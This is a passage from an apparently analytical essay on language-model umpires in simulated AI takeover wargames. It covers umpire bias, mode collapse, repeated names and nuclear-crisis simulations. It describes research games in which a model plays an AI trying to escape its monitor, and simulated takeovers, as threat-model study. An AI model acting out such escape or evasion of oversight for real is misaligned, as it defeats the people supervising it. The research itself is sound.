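|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 32.6 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 30.0 |

The typical total error is the square root of the expected squared error. From the second run on, bias contributes more to it than chance does. The last 900 runs reduce the error by about a quarter of a point.

In a real takeover game nobody knows p, so nobody can calculate an umpire's bias. Comparing umpires at least gives a lower limit, because if two umpires are 60 points apart, at least one must be off by 30 points or more. Twenty games under each umpire would give about 16 takeovers under one and 4 under the other, revealing a problem that another thousand games with A alone could not.

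Researchers can also express this as a loss of variety, using entropy. If ending i has probability p_i, the entropy of the endings is −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, in bits. It is 0 when every run ends the same way and 1 bit when two endings are equally likely. If researchers pool equal numbers of runs from A and B, half the runs end in takeover and the entropy is 1 bit. The entropy of either umpire's runs alone is 0.72 bits. The remaining 0.28 bits come from the difference between the umpires.

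A team that has only used A can measure the 0.72 bits in A's runs but not the rest. It also can't tell from the entropy which kind of umpire it has, because B's runs also have 0.72 bits, although most of them end the opposite way. Epstein borrows a similar idea from generalisability theory, a branch of measurement theory that divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources, such as the rater, the occasion and the item. If takeover counts as 1 and any other ending as 0, the choice between A and B accounts for 36% of the variance.

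All this arithmetic assumes that A and B have fixed tendencies and that nothing else moves their results towards the truth. Whether actual model umpires meet these assumptions has to be tested.

### The case that run counts measure the umpire

The case against large run counts rests on four premises:

1. The umpire shapes the world that the players respond to.
2. The umpire's habits are stable.
3. Playing the game again keeps those habits.
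4. No outside check corrects them.

If all four are true, a thousand runs give a very good estimate of the AI takeovers one umpire tends to produce, but a poor estimate of how takeovers might go. The best-known recent experiments with models in wargames and simulated societies can test parts of this only indirectly, because they varied the players or the players' instructions but never the umpire, and none simulated an AI takeover.

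The premise that the umpire shapes the world plainly holds for a free umpire like the one in Snow Globe, but it fails when fixed code decides what actions do. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town, built for the company Emergence AI, where language-model agents can move, talk, vote, steal and punch each other. The software checks whether an action is available, so an agent can't vote unless it is at the town hall, however well it argues. Akkil and colleagues ran five such towns and changed only the model behind the agents, so the differences they found came from the agents or from chance.

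*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) removed the umpire almost entirely. Its players act as US national security officials during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. They recommend actions, but the next events are scripted. Whatever they recommend, the president uses a new AI-enabled weapon, which misfires and kills Chinese militia, and the players choose again. Their first move has no effect on the situation they face on the second. This makes players easier to compare, but a takeover game would be useless if the AI's first move had no effect on its second.

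A text-adventure game in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) shows how designers might restrict the umpire while still letting players' actions have consequences. One model, the interpreter, translates what the player writes into one of a few permitted operations. Ordinary code works out the result, and a second model, the narrator, describes the change. The narrator may add detail but not facts that a player could act on, and an automatic scanner flags any such facts it does add.

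In a game built like this, the narrator's habits can't affect who wins. They could still put the same tired engineer in every run, so the premise may hold for the cast but not for rulings and endings. The interpreter also has some influence. If a player invents a plan that matches none of the operations, the interpreter has to fit it into an existing one, and it may do this the same way every time. The designers log each translation so that somebody can check for this.

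League and Dawson assume that every instance of a model has the same biases, but their own games suggest that the biases depend on both the model and the game. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with AI players on both sides. They expected escalation, partly because *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) had reported forms of it in all five models tested. Instead, Red and Blue avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

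League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell what caused the difference from earlier studies. Players in their first two versions set their own goals, and players in all three wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, either of which could matter. They varied the situation and the players' goals but not the umpire, and they don't describe who or what ruled on the moves. This omission matters because someone or something has to decide what freely written moves achieve, and an umpire that rewarded negotiation would also have produced peaceful games.

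League and Dawson most wanted to explain the results of Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model chose from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. If the games were independent draws from one process, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, but that wouldn't account for how the rate might change with a different setup. League and Dawson saw no nuclear attacks before they changed Red's goal.

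Payne's players also behaved differently when games had a deadline. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. Three games of each kind is a tiny sample, and the scenarios differed in other ways, but an analyst who had seen only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged both models. Payne varied the players and scenarios but not the umpiring. If umpires' behavior also depends on the scenario, though, a habit measured in one takeover scenario may not carry over to the next.

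This weakens the premise less than it might seem to, because in a thousand runs of one scenario, the umpire's habits only have to be stable within that scenario. But it is risky to generalise from one game that Gemini is a lenient umpire. Akkil and colleagues similarly found that a model behaved differently in a town whose agents ran on a mixture of models than it did among copies of itself. An umpire's habits might therefore depend partly on who is playing.

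League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher's thumb on a scale. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a very precise wrong answer, and so does running one model a thousand times. They are right about the bias term in the formula, which repetition doesn't reduce. But averaging over repeated runs does reduce the variance term, and some of the most widely reported results in the field come from single runs.

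The five Emergence World towns each began with 10 agents and were meant to run for 15 days. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reports that the town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no crime and kept its whole population, while the one run by Grok 4.1 Fast had 183 crimes and lost its whole population within four days. Gemini 3 Flash's agents committed 683 crimes. GPT-5-mini's agents committed two crimes and all died within a week after neglecting their own survival.

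Some of the striking differences between the four models are probably real, but each model's town ran only once, so nobody can separate the model's tendencies from luck. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town from its published materials and ran it 79 times across four studies, using only Grok agents. Runs with identical rules varied so much that they recommend several runs for every condition. They also reproduced the original baseline, which is some evidence that Grok's violence wasn't a fluke.

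Both groups studied players rather than umpires. A team needs enough runs to know what its umpire tends to do, but further runs add little. In the example with umpires A and B, a few dozen would be plenty.

Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with simulated teams run by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now long out of date. They ran 80 simulated games for each configuration. Most model games lack a large group of people who played the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, therefore matched the experts on the most actions, though it was also the most likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

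Running eighty more games with GPT-4o, or any number, would have measured its preferences more precisely without revealing that they differed from the experts' on 12 actions. However, this comparison was between players, and checking an umpire would require people to rule on the same moves. Even that check could miss errors, because experts have never seen an AI takeover and may share mistakes with the texts that models learned from.

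Comparing several models helps only with the habits they don't share. Payne reports that none of his three models ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under acute pressure. Someone who swapped one of these models for another would have seen the same result, and it would have looked like a fact about nuclear crises. League and Dawson's players did find ways out, so the cause may have been Payne's game rather than the models. League and Dawson suggest calibrating players against game theory, historical cases and human play, but concede that none of these fully solves the problem. Payne also thinks such simulations are useful only if properly calibrated against human reasoning.

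A takeover umpire is harder to calibrate than a player, but researchers could still check some of its odds. Nobody has data on AI takeovers, but companies have records of how often they notice a stolen password, how long a security review takes and how quickly a rented server goes offline after a complaint. Researchers could compare the umpire's odds on these small questions with the records and find out whether they are badly wrong. Its odds on whether a superintelligent AI can talk a president out of a shutdown would remain guesswork.

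### The case for running models anyway

Human games aren't a safe alternative either. In CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, Jensen, Atalan and Tadross point out that a typical analytical wargame for the US government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars and produces a report with too little detail for anyone to replicate the game. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.) They also accuse human designers of picking the most frightening starting position possible, so that every game leads to war. With models, designers could write many starting positions cheaply, keep every prompt and let others repeat the work.

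Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargaming practitioner, goes further and says that with AI, designers can run a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions, opposing moves and dice rolls, and look at "the full range of outcomes" before any people sit down to play. Those changes would add real variety, since a decent umpire will respond to a different starting position. But the paper doesn't list the umpire among the things to change. If the umpire always rules that an AI can talk its way past a guard, whatever the starting position, the runs will include no futures in which the guard refuses.

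League and Dawson's better defence is that researchers can control models in ways they can't control people. A human umpire is influenced by the last game, gets tired and may be the only person available. Three facilitators ran all 43 games in the Intelligence Rising review, and nobody can replay those games with three others. With a model, researchers can start afresh each time, change one line of the instructions and collect hundreds of games in hours. A model brings the same bias to every game, but researchers can easily swap in another company's model.

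It is less certain how far instructions can change a model. In Lamparth and colleagues' games, describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. Adding the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation and protecting American lives, made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often, perhaps because it weighed the two differently than the experts did. But League and Dawson's players changed course when given a goal, and war became far more common in Snow Globe when both leaders had hawkish instructions. Newer models generally follow instructions better, but anyone who tells an umpire to be sceptical should still check that its rulings changed as well as its tone.

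Control also makes some uses of repeated runs valid even when the umpire is biased. Suppose a team wants to know whether a pause in AI development helps. With a pause, takeovers fall from 80% of runs to 60% under umpire A, and from 20% to 15% under umpire B. The two umpires produce very different takeover rates, but under both, a pause cuts the risk by a quarter. A comparison like this can be valid if the bias affects runs with and without a pause in the same proportion. It isn't valid if the umpire is biased about pauses themselves, for example by assuming that rivals always cheat on them.

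Repeated runs can also reveal routes to takeover that a security team hadn't considered. If an umpire allows an unusual route in 1% of runs, the team has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 runs and will almost certainly see it in 1,000. The 1% may be far above or below the route's real probability, but that hardly matters if the team only needs to learn of the route so it can investigate. More runs can't reveal a route that the umpire never allows.

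League and Dawson want a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of a model, to learn whether escalation comes from the model or the game. They would vary whether players have their own goals or assigned ones, and whether they write moves freely or pick from a menu. The design is sensible, but it doesn't vary the umpire. Freely written moves need more interpretation than menu choices, so switching between them changes how much the umpire decides as well as how much freedom the players have. Unless League and Dawson also vary the umpire, they could attribute to the players a difference that the umpire caused. Their two follow-up studies, on recitation and on other models, don't vary the umpire either.

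### What the results could be used for

In *Position*, Matlin argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, backed by evidence that outsiders can inspect. Two of the dangers Matlin names, "adjudication opacity" and "escalation-through-adjudication", concern the umpire directly. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to stress-test models that might influence real decisions. These tests can expose failures, but passing them doesn't show that a model is safe.

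This standard is demanding for a takeover game. A long record of runs would document the variance, but the safety case would have to address the bias, and there is little evidence about that. Human wargames have informed policy for two centuries without meeting the standard, as defenders could point out, but few people would mistake the opinion of twelve players and a facilitator for a measurement. A working group of the Military Operations Research Society, whose work Epstein cites, worried most about games that look sound but mislead the people who have to act on them. A figure of 80%, plus or minus 2.5 points, from a thousand runs with one umpire would fit that description well, because the margin reflects only the variance between runs.

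Panda and Reddie (2026) make a more basic objection in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, and that a game played only by models yields data about models. They call it a "category error" to treat that data as evidence about how people would fight a nuclear war. They are happy for models to assist in human games, including by helping umpires judge whether an unusual move is plausible. League and Dawson agree that all-model games mostly produce data about models, but they think models are worth studying because officials will increasingly use them to help make decisions.

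A takeover game complicates this dispute because one of its main actors is an AI. Data about how models behave in that role may be exactly what researchers want, although a current model pretending to be a future one is an indirect source. The umpire, by contrast, stands in for computer networks, voters, engineers and armies, and its rulings are evidence about them only to the extent that it represents them accurately. The rulings also have a narrower use as data about the model itself. If a government asks the same model whether a stolen password is a serious risk, it will help to know that the model ruled the risk minor in 950 of 1,000 games.

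## Why one model keeps telling the same story

A language model often has many acceptable ways to continue a text but keeps choosing the same few. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, which in statistics is the most common value in a set. No one seems to have measured it in takeover games, so the evidence comes from ordinary text generation, such as jokes, metaphors and stories, and from experiments in which models stand in for human subjects.

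### What the training text leaves behind

A language model first learns to predict text written mostly by people. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, called a base model, as a mixture of everyone who wrote that text. Given the start of a conversation, a base model in effect picks a plausible speaker and continues as that person. If many different people could plausibly be speaking, the continuations should vary about as much as people do.

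A base model still produces some kinds of story more often than others, because writers do. Suppose most of the stories about escaped AIs in the training text include an engineer whom nobody believes. A model that had learned the text perfectly would put her in most of its own stories too. It would be reproducing what people write, but an umpire is supposed to judge what would happen, and the two can differ a good deal. Writers pick events that make good stories, so they tend to leave out breaches that somebody quickly finds and closes, however common those may be.

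### How raters' tastes sharpen the odds

Post-training then narrows the range further. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this narrowing to the people who judge the model's answers. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and to believe it more readily. The paper calls the resulting preference for conventional answers typicality bias.

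Let x be a prompt, y an answer, and π_ref(y | x) the probability that the base model gives that answer. Because the base model has learned from so much text, this probability is a rough measure of how typical the answer is. The reward that post-training aims for is then

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, α is how strongly raters favour typical text, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

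Post-training looks for new probabilities, π, that earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model. In the standard version, it maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π_ref, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A large β keeps the model close to where it started. The best solution multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The noise cancels in the rescaling. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β, so

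π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If raters don't care about typicality, α is 0, γ is 1, and only real quality changes the odds. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. When answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so the trained model raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. Typicality therefore decides between equally good answers, and it matters most where there are many of them, as in fiction.

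Suppose a base model would end a story about an escaped AI with a last-minute shutdown 50% of the time, a negotiated pause 30% and a takeover 20%, and raters think all three endings equally good. If α equals β, then γ is 2, so each probability is squared. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 65.8% for the shutdown, 23.7% for the pause and 10.5% for the takeover.

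| Ending | Base model | After training, γ = 2 | After training, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-minute shutdown | 50% | 66% | 92% |
| Negotiated pause | 30% | 24% | 7% |
| Takeover | 20% | 11% | 1% |

No rater disliked the takeover ending. It became rare only because it was a little less familiar to begin with.

To check that α is positive, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

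This is good evidence that raters have the bias, but weaker evidence about how much collapse it causes. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and the clearer one may also be more typical, so part of α may reflect real quality. The value 0.57 also can't go straight into the formula for γ, because the estimates use log probability per token while the formula concerns whole answers, and because γ also depends on the developer's choice of β.

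The lack of variety probably has other causes besides typicality bias. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, attribute it to both rounds of training, because the first rewards likely text and the second rewards what users like. Not every part of post-training narrows a model, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that training on example answers can leave a model either less or more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the data. It also reviews evidence that training on preferences reduces variety, and that collecting more preferences doesn't fix this. Even a perfect estimate of what raters like would include their preference for conventional text.

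### A game in which people differ and models don't

Economists use the money-request game to study how far ahead people think. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels, and each gets what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is safe, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 does better by asking for 19, a player who expects 19 does better by asking for 18, and so on down.

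People give a range of answers. In the original experiment, 32% of the 108 students asked for 17, 30% for 18, 12% for 19 and 6% for 20, and the rest asked for less than 17, as reported in *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025). Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024, *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*) had eight models play the game 1,000 times each, in separate sessions. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time. When Manning and Horton later ran GPT-4o 1,000 times, it asked for 19 in 87% of plays.

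The answer 19 isn't wrong in itself. But researchers were hoping to use the model in place of a crowd, even though running it 1,000 times is arguably more like asking one person 1,000 times, and that person might also stick to a favourite number. A takeover umpire has a similar job, since it has to stand in for voters, engineers, generals and many others, who wouldn't all react in the same way.

GPT-4 also gave the same answer when the rules changed. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. This makes 20 look more attractive, and the share of students asking for 19 rose from 12% to 47%. GPT-4 still asked for 19 every time, which matched the most common student answer only because the students had changed theirs. This resembles the models that invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game, but it is weaker evidence of mere habit because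 19 is a sensible request under both sets of rules.

### Fixed instructions and a growing transcript

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that a collapsed model's most common answer changes with the prompt. Gao and colleagues' results fit this well. When they translated the rules into Chinese, GPT-4's most common answer changed from 19 to 20, but its answers did not become more varied, since it chose 20 almost every time.

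Game designers usually write an umpire's instructions once and use them in every run. This makes runs comparable, but it also means that the same story is the most likely one each time. Even an instruction such as Snow Globe's "Include unexpected consequences" may produce the same unexpected consequence again and again. Kang and colleagues cite evidence that the rigid templates developers use to mark each speaker's turn in chat training further reduce variety.

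From the second turn on, the umpire's earlier narration is part of its prompt. If its first turn ended with an ignored warning, the most likely next events are whatever usually follows an ignored warning in stories. Models also tend to imitate answers in their prompt. When Gao and colleagues showed their models three sample answers to the money-request game, the models' answers mostly clustered around the samples. An umpire's earlier turns may act as samples too, setting the tone, pace and kinds of events for later turns.

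A modest preference at each turn can add up over a game. Suppose the umpire picks one of three equally good developments at each of eight turns, with base probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%. A base model would choose the favourite at all eight turns in about 4 runs out of 1,000. With γ at 2, the favourite's probability is 66%, and the umpire would choose it at all eight turns in about 35 runs out of 1,000. This treats the turns as independent. In a real game, an early departure from the usual plot could make later departures more likely, and a usual opening could make them less likely. The runs might then split into a large group that follows the standard story and a scattering of others.

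### How much models repeat themselves

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of repetition. The researchers selected 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and had each model answer each request 50 times. They report on 25 models in detail. To compare answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction.

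When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models described it as a river, and a smaller group of answers described it as a weaver.

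If models from different companies converge like this, swapping one umpire for another may change less than a designer hopes. Epstein's two free umpires gave different rulings in some cases, but the stories around those rulings could still have been much the same.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study overstated its case. Two answers to the same request will share a topic, a length and a style even when their ideas differ, so almost any writer looks repetitive when those answers are compared with answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs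 in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. The repetition is real, but there is much less of it than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests.

They also ran 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on twelve topics, with 50 answers per model for each topic. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, about the same as in the original study. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers about time. Some models offered several metaphors, and among the answers that settled on one, 85% used a river. Time was one of the least varied topics, so the other topics can't be judged by it. Across all twelve, the most common idea still accounted for 48% of the answers that a labelling model could classify.

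Neither study compares the models with people. Time as a river is one of the oldest metaphors, and human writers might pick it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), which includes a small human comparison, gave 20 models 1,100 prompts, took ten answers to each, and counted how many were meaningfully different. Two answers counted as the same if a reader who had seen one would gain little from the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names counted as one. A small model trained on the researchers' judgements did the counting. It matched their judgements on 79% of test pairs, so the counts are approximate. Out of ten answers, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different ones, Gemini 2.0 Pro 2.3 and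 Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8.

Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their answers varied more than those of most of the models. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The eight researchers were all from one university, and Zhang, Diddee and colleagues expect a broader group to vary more. They also note that a user who wants reliable advice may prefer to get the same recommendation each time.

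### Whether temperature helps

In theory, raising the sampling temperature should undo typicality bias. Raising probabilities to the power γ has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, so sampling at a temperature of γ reverses it. In the example with three endings, sampling the trained model at a temperature of 2 would return their probabilities from 66, 24 and 11% to 50, 30 and 20%.

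That works only if a whole ending is a single token. In practice, temperature acts on one token at a time, and raising it shrinks the differences in probability between all tokens, including between sensible and nonsensical ones. A model at high temperature may write "time is a patient, silt-dark river" instead of "time is a river" long before it writes that time is a thief, and at some point its output stops making sense. Temperature also has little effect when one answer is far more likely than the rest. If a model gives one answer 99.9% of the time and a single alternative otherwise, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves the more likely answer at 97%.

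Gao and colleagues got about the same results at temperatures of 0.5 and 1. Jiang and colleagues went up to 2, using min-p, a filter that drops the most improbable tokens to keep the text readable. Extreme repetition became less common, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other ways of sampling. Jiang and colleagues' main test also used a filter, top-p sampling, which, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, restricts the draw to the most likely tokens. Their setting of 0.9 excluded the rarest tokens, which together make up about a tenth of the probability. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues still found few different answers at a temperature of 1, which they regard as the best case for variety because most services use a lower temperature or top-p by default.

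### Base models, larger models and reasoning

If post-training causes much of the collapse, models without it should write more varied text. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, asking each to continue conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and chats with AI assistants. The base models' continuations were more varied and closer to what people had written. The post-trained models gave high probabilities to their own text and much lower ones to human text, while the base models gave the two nearly equal probabilities.

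This comparison of models before and after post-training supports the account, but it can't separate the effect of the raters' tastes from the rest of post-training. The models were also fairly small, with between 7 and 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they were imitating people in conversation rather than umpiring. A base model would be hard to use as an umpire, because an umpire has to remember in turn eight what the Chinese government was trying to do in turn two. Kang and colleagues found that base models sometimes wander off topic and, in a long conversation, can lose track of what a speaker wanted.

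Larger models seem to make the problem worse more often than better. The table gives some of Zhang, Diddee and colleagues' results. The last column is a combined score for quality and novelty, to which a repeated answer adds nothing.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Combined score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 2.9 |
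| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 3.3 |

The trend has exceptions. The largest Llama gave more varied answers than the 70B version, and GPT-4o gave slightly more varied answers than its smaller version. Variety also isn't always useful. The smallest Llama was the most varied model in the study, but its combined score was lower than GPT-4o's because so many of its answers were poor. In the money-request game, GPT-3.5 spread its choices even more widely than people did, partly because it misread the rules and often asked for 12, 15 or 16 as the most it could safely get. An umpire that produced varied futures by misreading the players' moves would not be an improvement.

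Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that asking a model for several answers, with a probability for each, increases variety 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Collapse may therefore limit what a model produces by default rather than what it can produce, especially in larger models.

Asking a model to reason before answering seems to increase variety a little, depending on the task. On Zhang, Yu and colleagues' 0 to 100 scale, step-by-step reasoning raised variety from 11.4 to 12.2 for poems, from 22.2 to 23.2 for stories and from 30.0 to 39.9 for jokes. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 reasoned step by step and still asked for 19 every time. These tests only added an instruction to reason, and there is little direct evidence on how varied the answers are by default from models trained to reason at length. Nearly all the models in this research are now old. Schaeffer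 and colleagues' figure of 0.805 is the best sign that the problem has lasted, but they used different prompts from the original study, so the two figures can't show a trend.

### From single prompts to a whole game

Most of these experiments sent a model the same short prompt many times. An umpire's prompt changes whenever the players do something different, which should make its stories more varied, though it isn't clear by how much. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found that rewording a prompt increased variety only slightly, but rewording leaves the request unchanged, whereas a bribe and a cyberattack call for different replies. GPT-4 didn't adjust to the new rules of the money-request game, which suggests that a model can overlook even a change that matters, but this was one old model in one very simple game.

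The closest thing to a multi-turn test is another experiment by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in which a persuader asked people played by models to donate to a children's charity. Each model took on the persona of a real participant, so the prompts differed, and the conversation lasted several turns. The simulated donations still matched the human ones less well with ordinary prompting than when the model drafted several possible replies at each turn and the software picked one. Different personas and a live partner therefore weren't enough to restore the human range, although here too the model was a player and not an umpire.

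An umpire has access to its earlier turns but not its earlier games. This may matter a great deal, because Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found that models became about as varied as the human group when they could see their previous answers and had to give a different one. Within a game, an umpire has the information it needs to avoid repeating itself, though Snow Globe's umpire often failed to. In the next game, it has no record that it has already used the ignored warning forty times. Players in one game may find the story surprising, and only someone who reads many transcripts would notice the pattern.

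The tie-breaker account also implies that collapse should affect some parts of a game more than others. Typicality has the most influence on choices such as who discovers the breach, where many answers are equally good. It should have less influence on whether a stolen password opens a particular server, which is closer to a question of fact. Epstein's results are at least compatible with this. His free umpires changed some outcomes on a second pass, while a fully collapsed umpire would have changed none. But he didn't measure the stories, and a ruling may change because the question is hard rather than because the umpire produces varied stories. Testing the idea would require repeated runs and a comparison of both the rulings and the narration.

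Collapse is plainly a fault when an umpire has to generate chance outcomes. *NoveltyBench* includes a prompt to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, and the five GPT-4o rolls printed in the paper are 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Five rolls of a fair die would fall that close together about 1% of the time. If an umpire rolled like this in a game where the AI needed a 12 or higher to escape, the AI would escape every time, though a fair die would give it a 45% chance. Epstein avoided the problem by supplying the rolls himself, and any designer can do the same with a few lines of code.

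## Recurring characters and stock plots

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the only published paper known to describe the storytelling habits of a takeover game's umpire, and it does so in passing. The paper studies how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. One of its tests is set in 2028 at OpenMind, a fictional company close to building an AI with human-like abilities in all areas. One model plays OpenMind's AI, another plays the system that monitors it, and a third, called the Narrator, is the umpire. In each of five simulated months, each player submits exactly five actions, and the Narrator combines them into one account of what happened. It then writes each player a version that leaves out whatever that player couldn't know. After the fifth month, the Narrator decides whether the AI has escaped.

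Engels and colleagues ran 50 games for each pair of 13 player models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since replaced, narrated all the games, and they all began from the same situation. In 12% of the transcripts, the scientist whom the AI hopes to influence is named Dr. Anya Sharma. If every model played every other model and itself, in both roles, there were 8,450 games, and Dr. Sharma appeared in about a thousand of them.

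The named scientist appeared even though the Narrator's instructions discouraged invention. Engels and colleagues told the Narrator in the opening prompt to be "faithful to the player's plans" and to try not to make up details, and the monthly prompt repeats the first instruction in capital letters. They also told it to be strict with vague plans. The scientist is a made-up detail unless a player mentioned her first. That could have happened in some games, since several players were Google models like the Narrator, but Engels and colleagues attribute her to the Narrator.

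### Where Dr. Sharma may have come from

Engels and colleagues suggest that Anya Sharma is a character from a site where people chat with AI personas. Their evidence is a single page that describes an Anya Sharma as an "underestimated security expert", which is not her job in the game. The page shows that somebody had used the name, but not that Gemini learned it there. The name on the page could even have come from a language model, because people often use language models to write such personas.

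Language models reuse names in fiction so often that Dr. Sharma's recurrence may need no special explanation. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to invent experts, using 30 prompts for each kind of request. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to the Narrator's model, used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about a single expert. When asked for two experts, it paired him with Lena Petrova 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its single-expert answers, and often paired her with Marcus Chen when asked for two. GPT's most common name, Elara Voss, had no regular partner.

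Brzozowski and Chung didn't measure how often any model produces the name Anya Sharma, but they found it listed alongside Marcus Chen and Elena Rodriguez, another name that earlier Claude models often used, on papers they believe a model wrote. A name that turns up in a wargame, on a chat site and on fake research papers looks more like a model's default than one site's invention. By 2026 such names had spread so widely that finding one on a web page was little evidence of where a model had learned it. On Zenodo, a repository for research papers, Brzozowski and Chung counted 1,655 fake records, 77 of which listed Elena Vasquez as an author.

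The chat-site explanation could still be right, because a small amount of training text can have a very large effect. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four recent models for a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. At least one of just eleven words (three first names, seven occupations and "lighthouse") appeared in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. The name Elias was about 900 times as common in the stories as in recent English-language novels. One of the models, OLMo 3, has public training data, so they could look for the source. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the eleven words.

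Lighthouse keepers were rare at every stage of training, which counts against the idea that mode collapse merely exaggerates what was already typical. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content pushes them towards a few safe stories, but they haven't tested this. Google doesn't publish Gemini's training data, so nobody outside the company can run the same search for Dr. Sharma.

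### A repeated name and a repeated role

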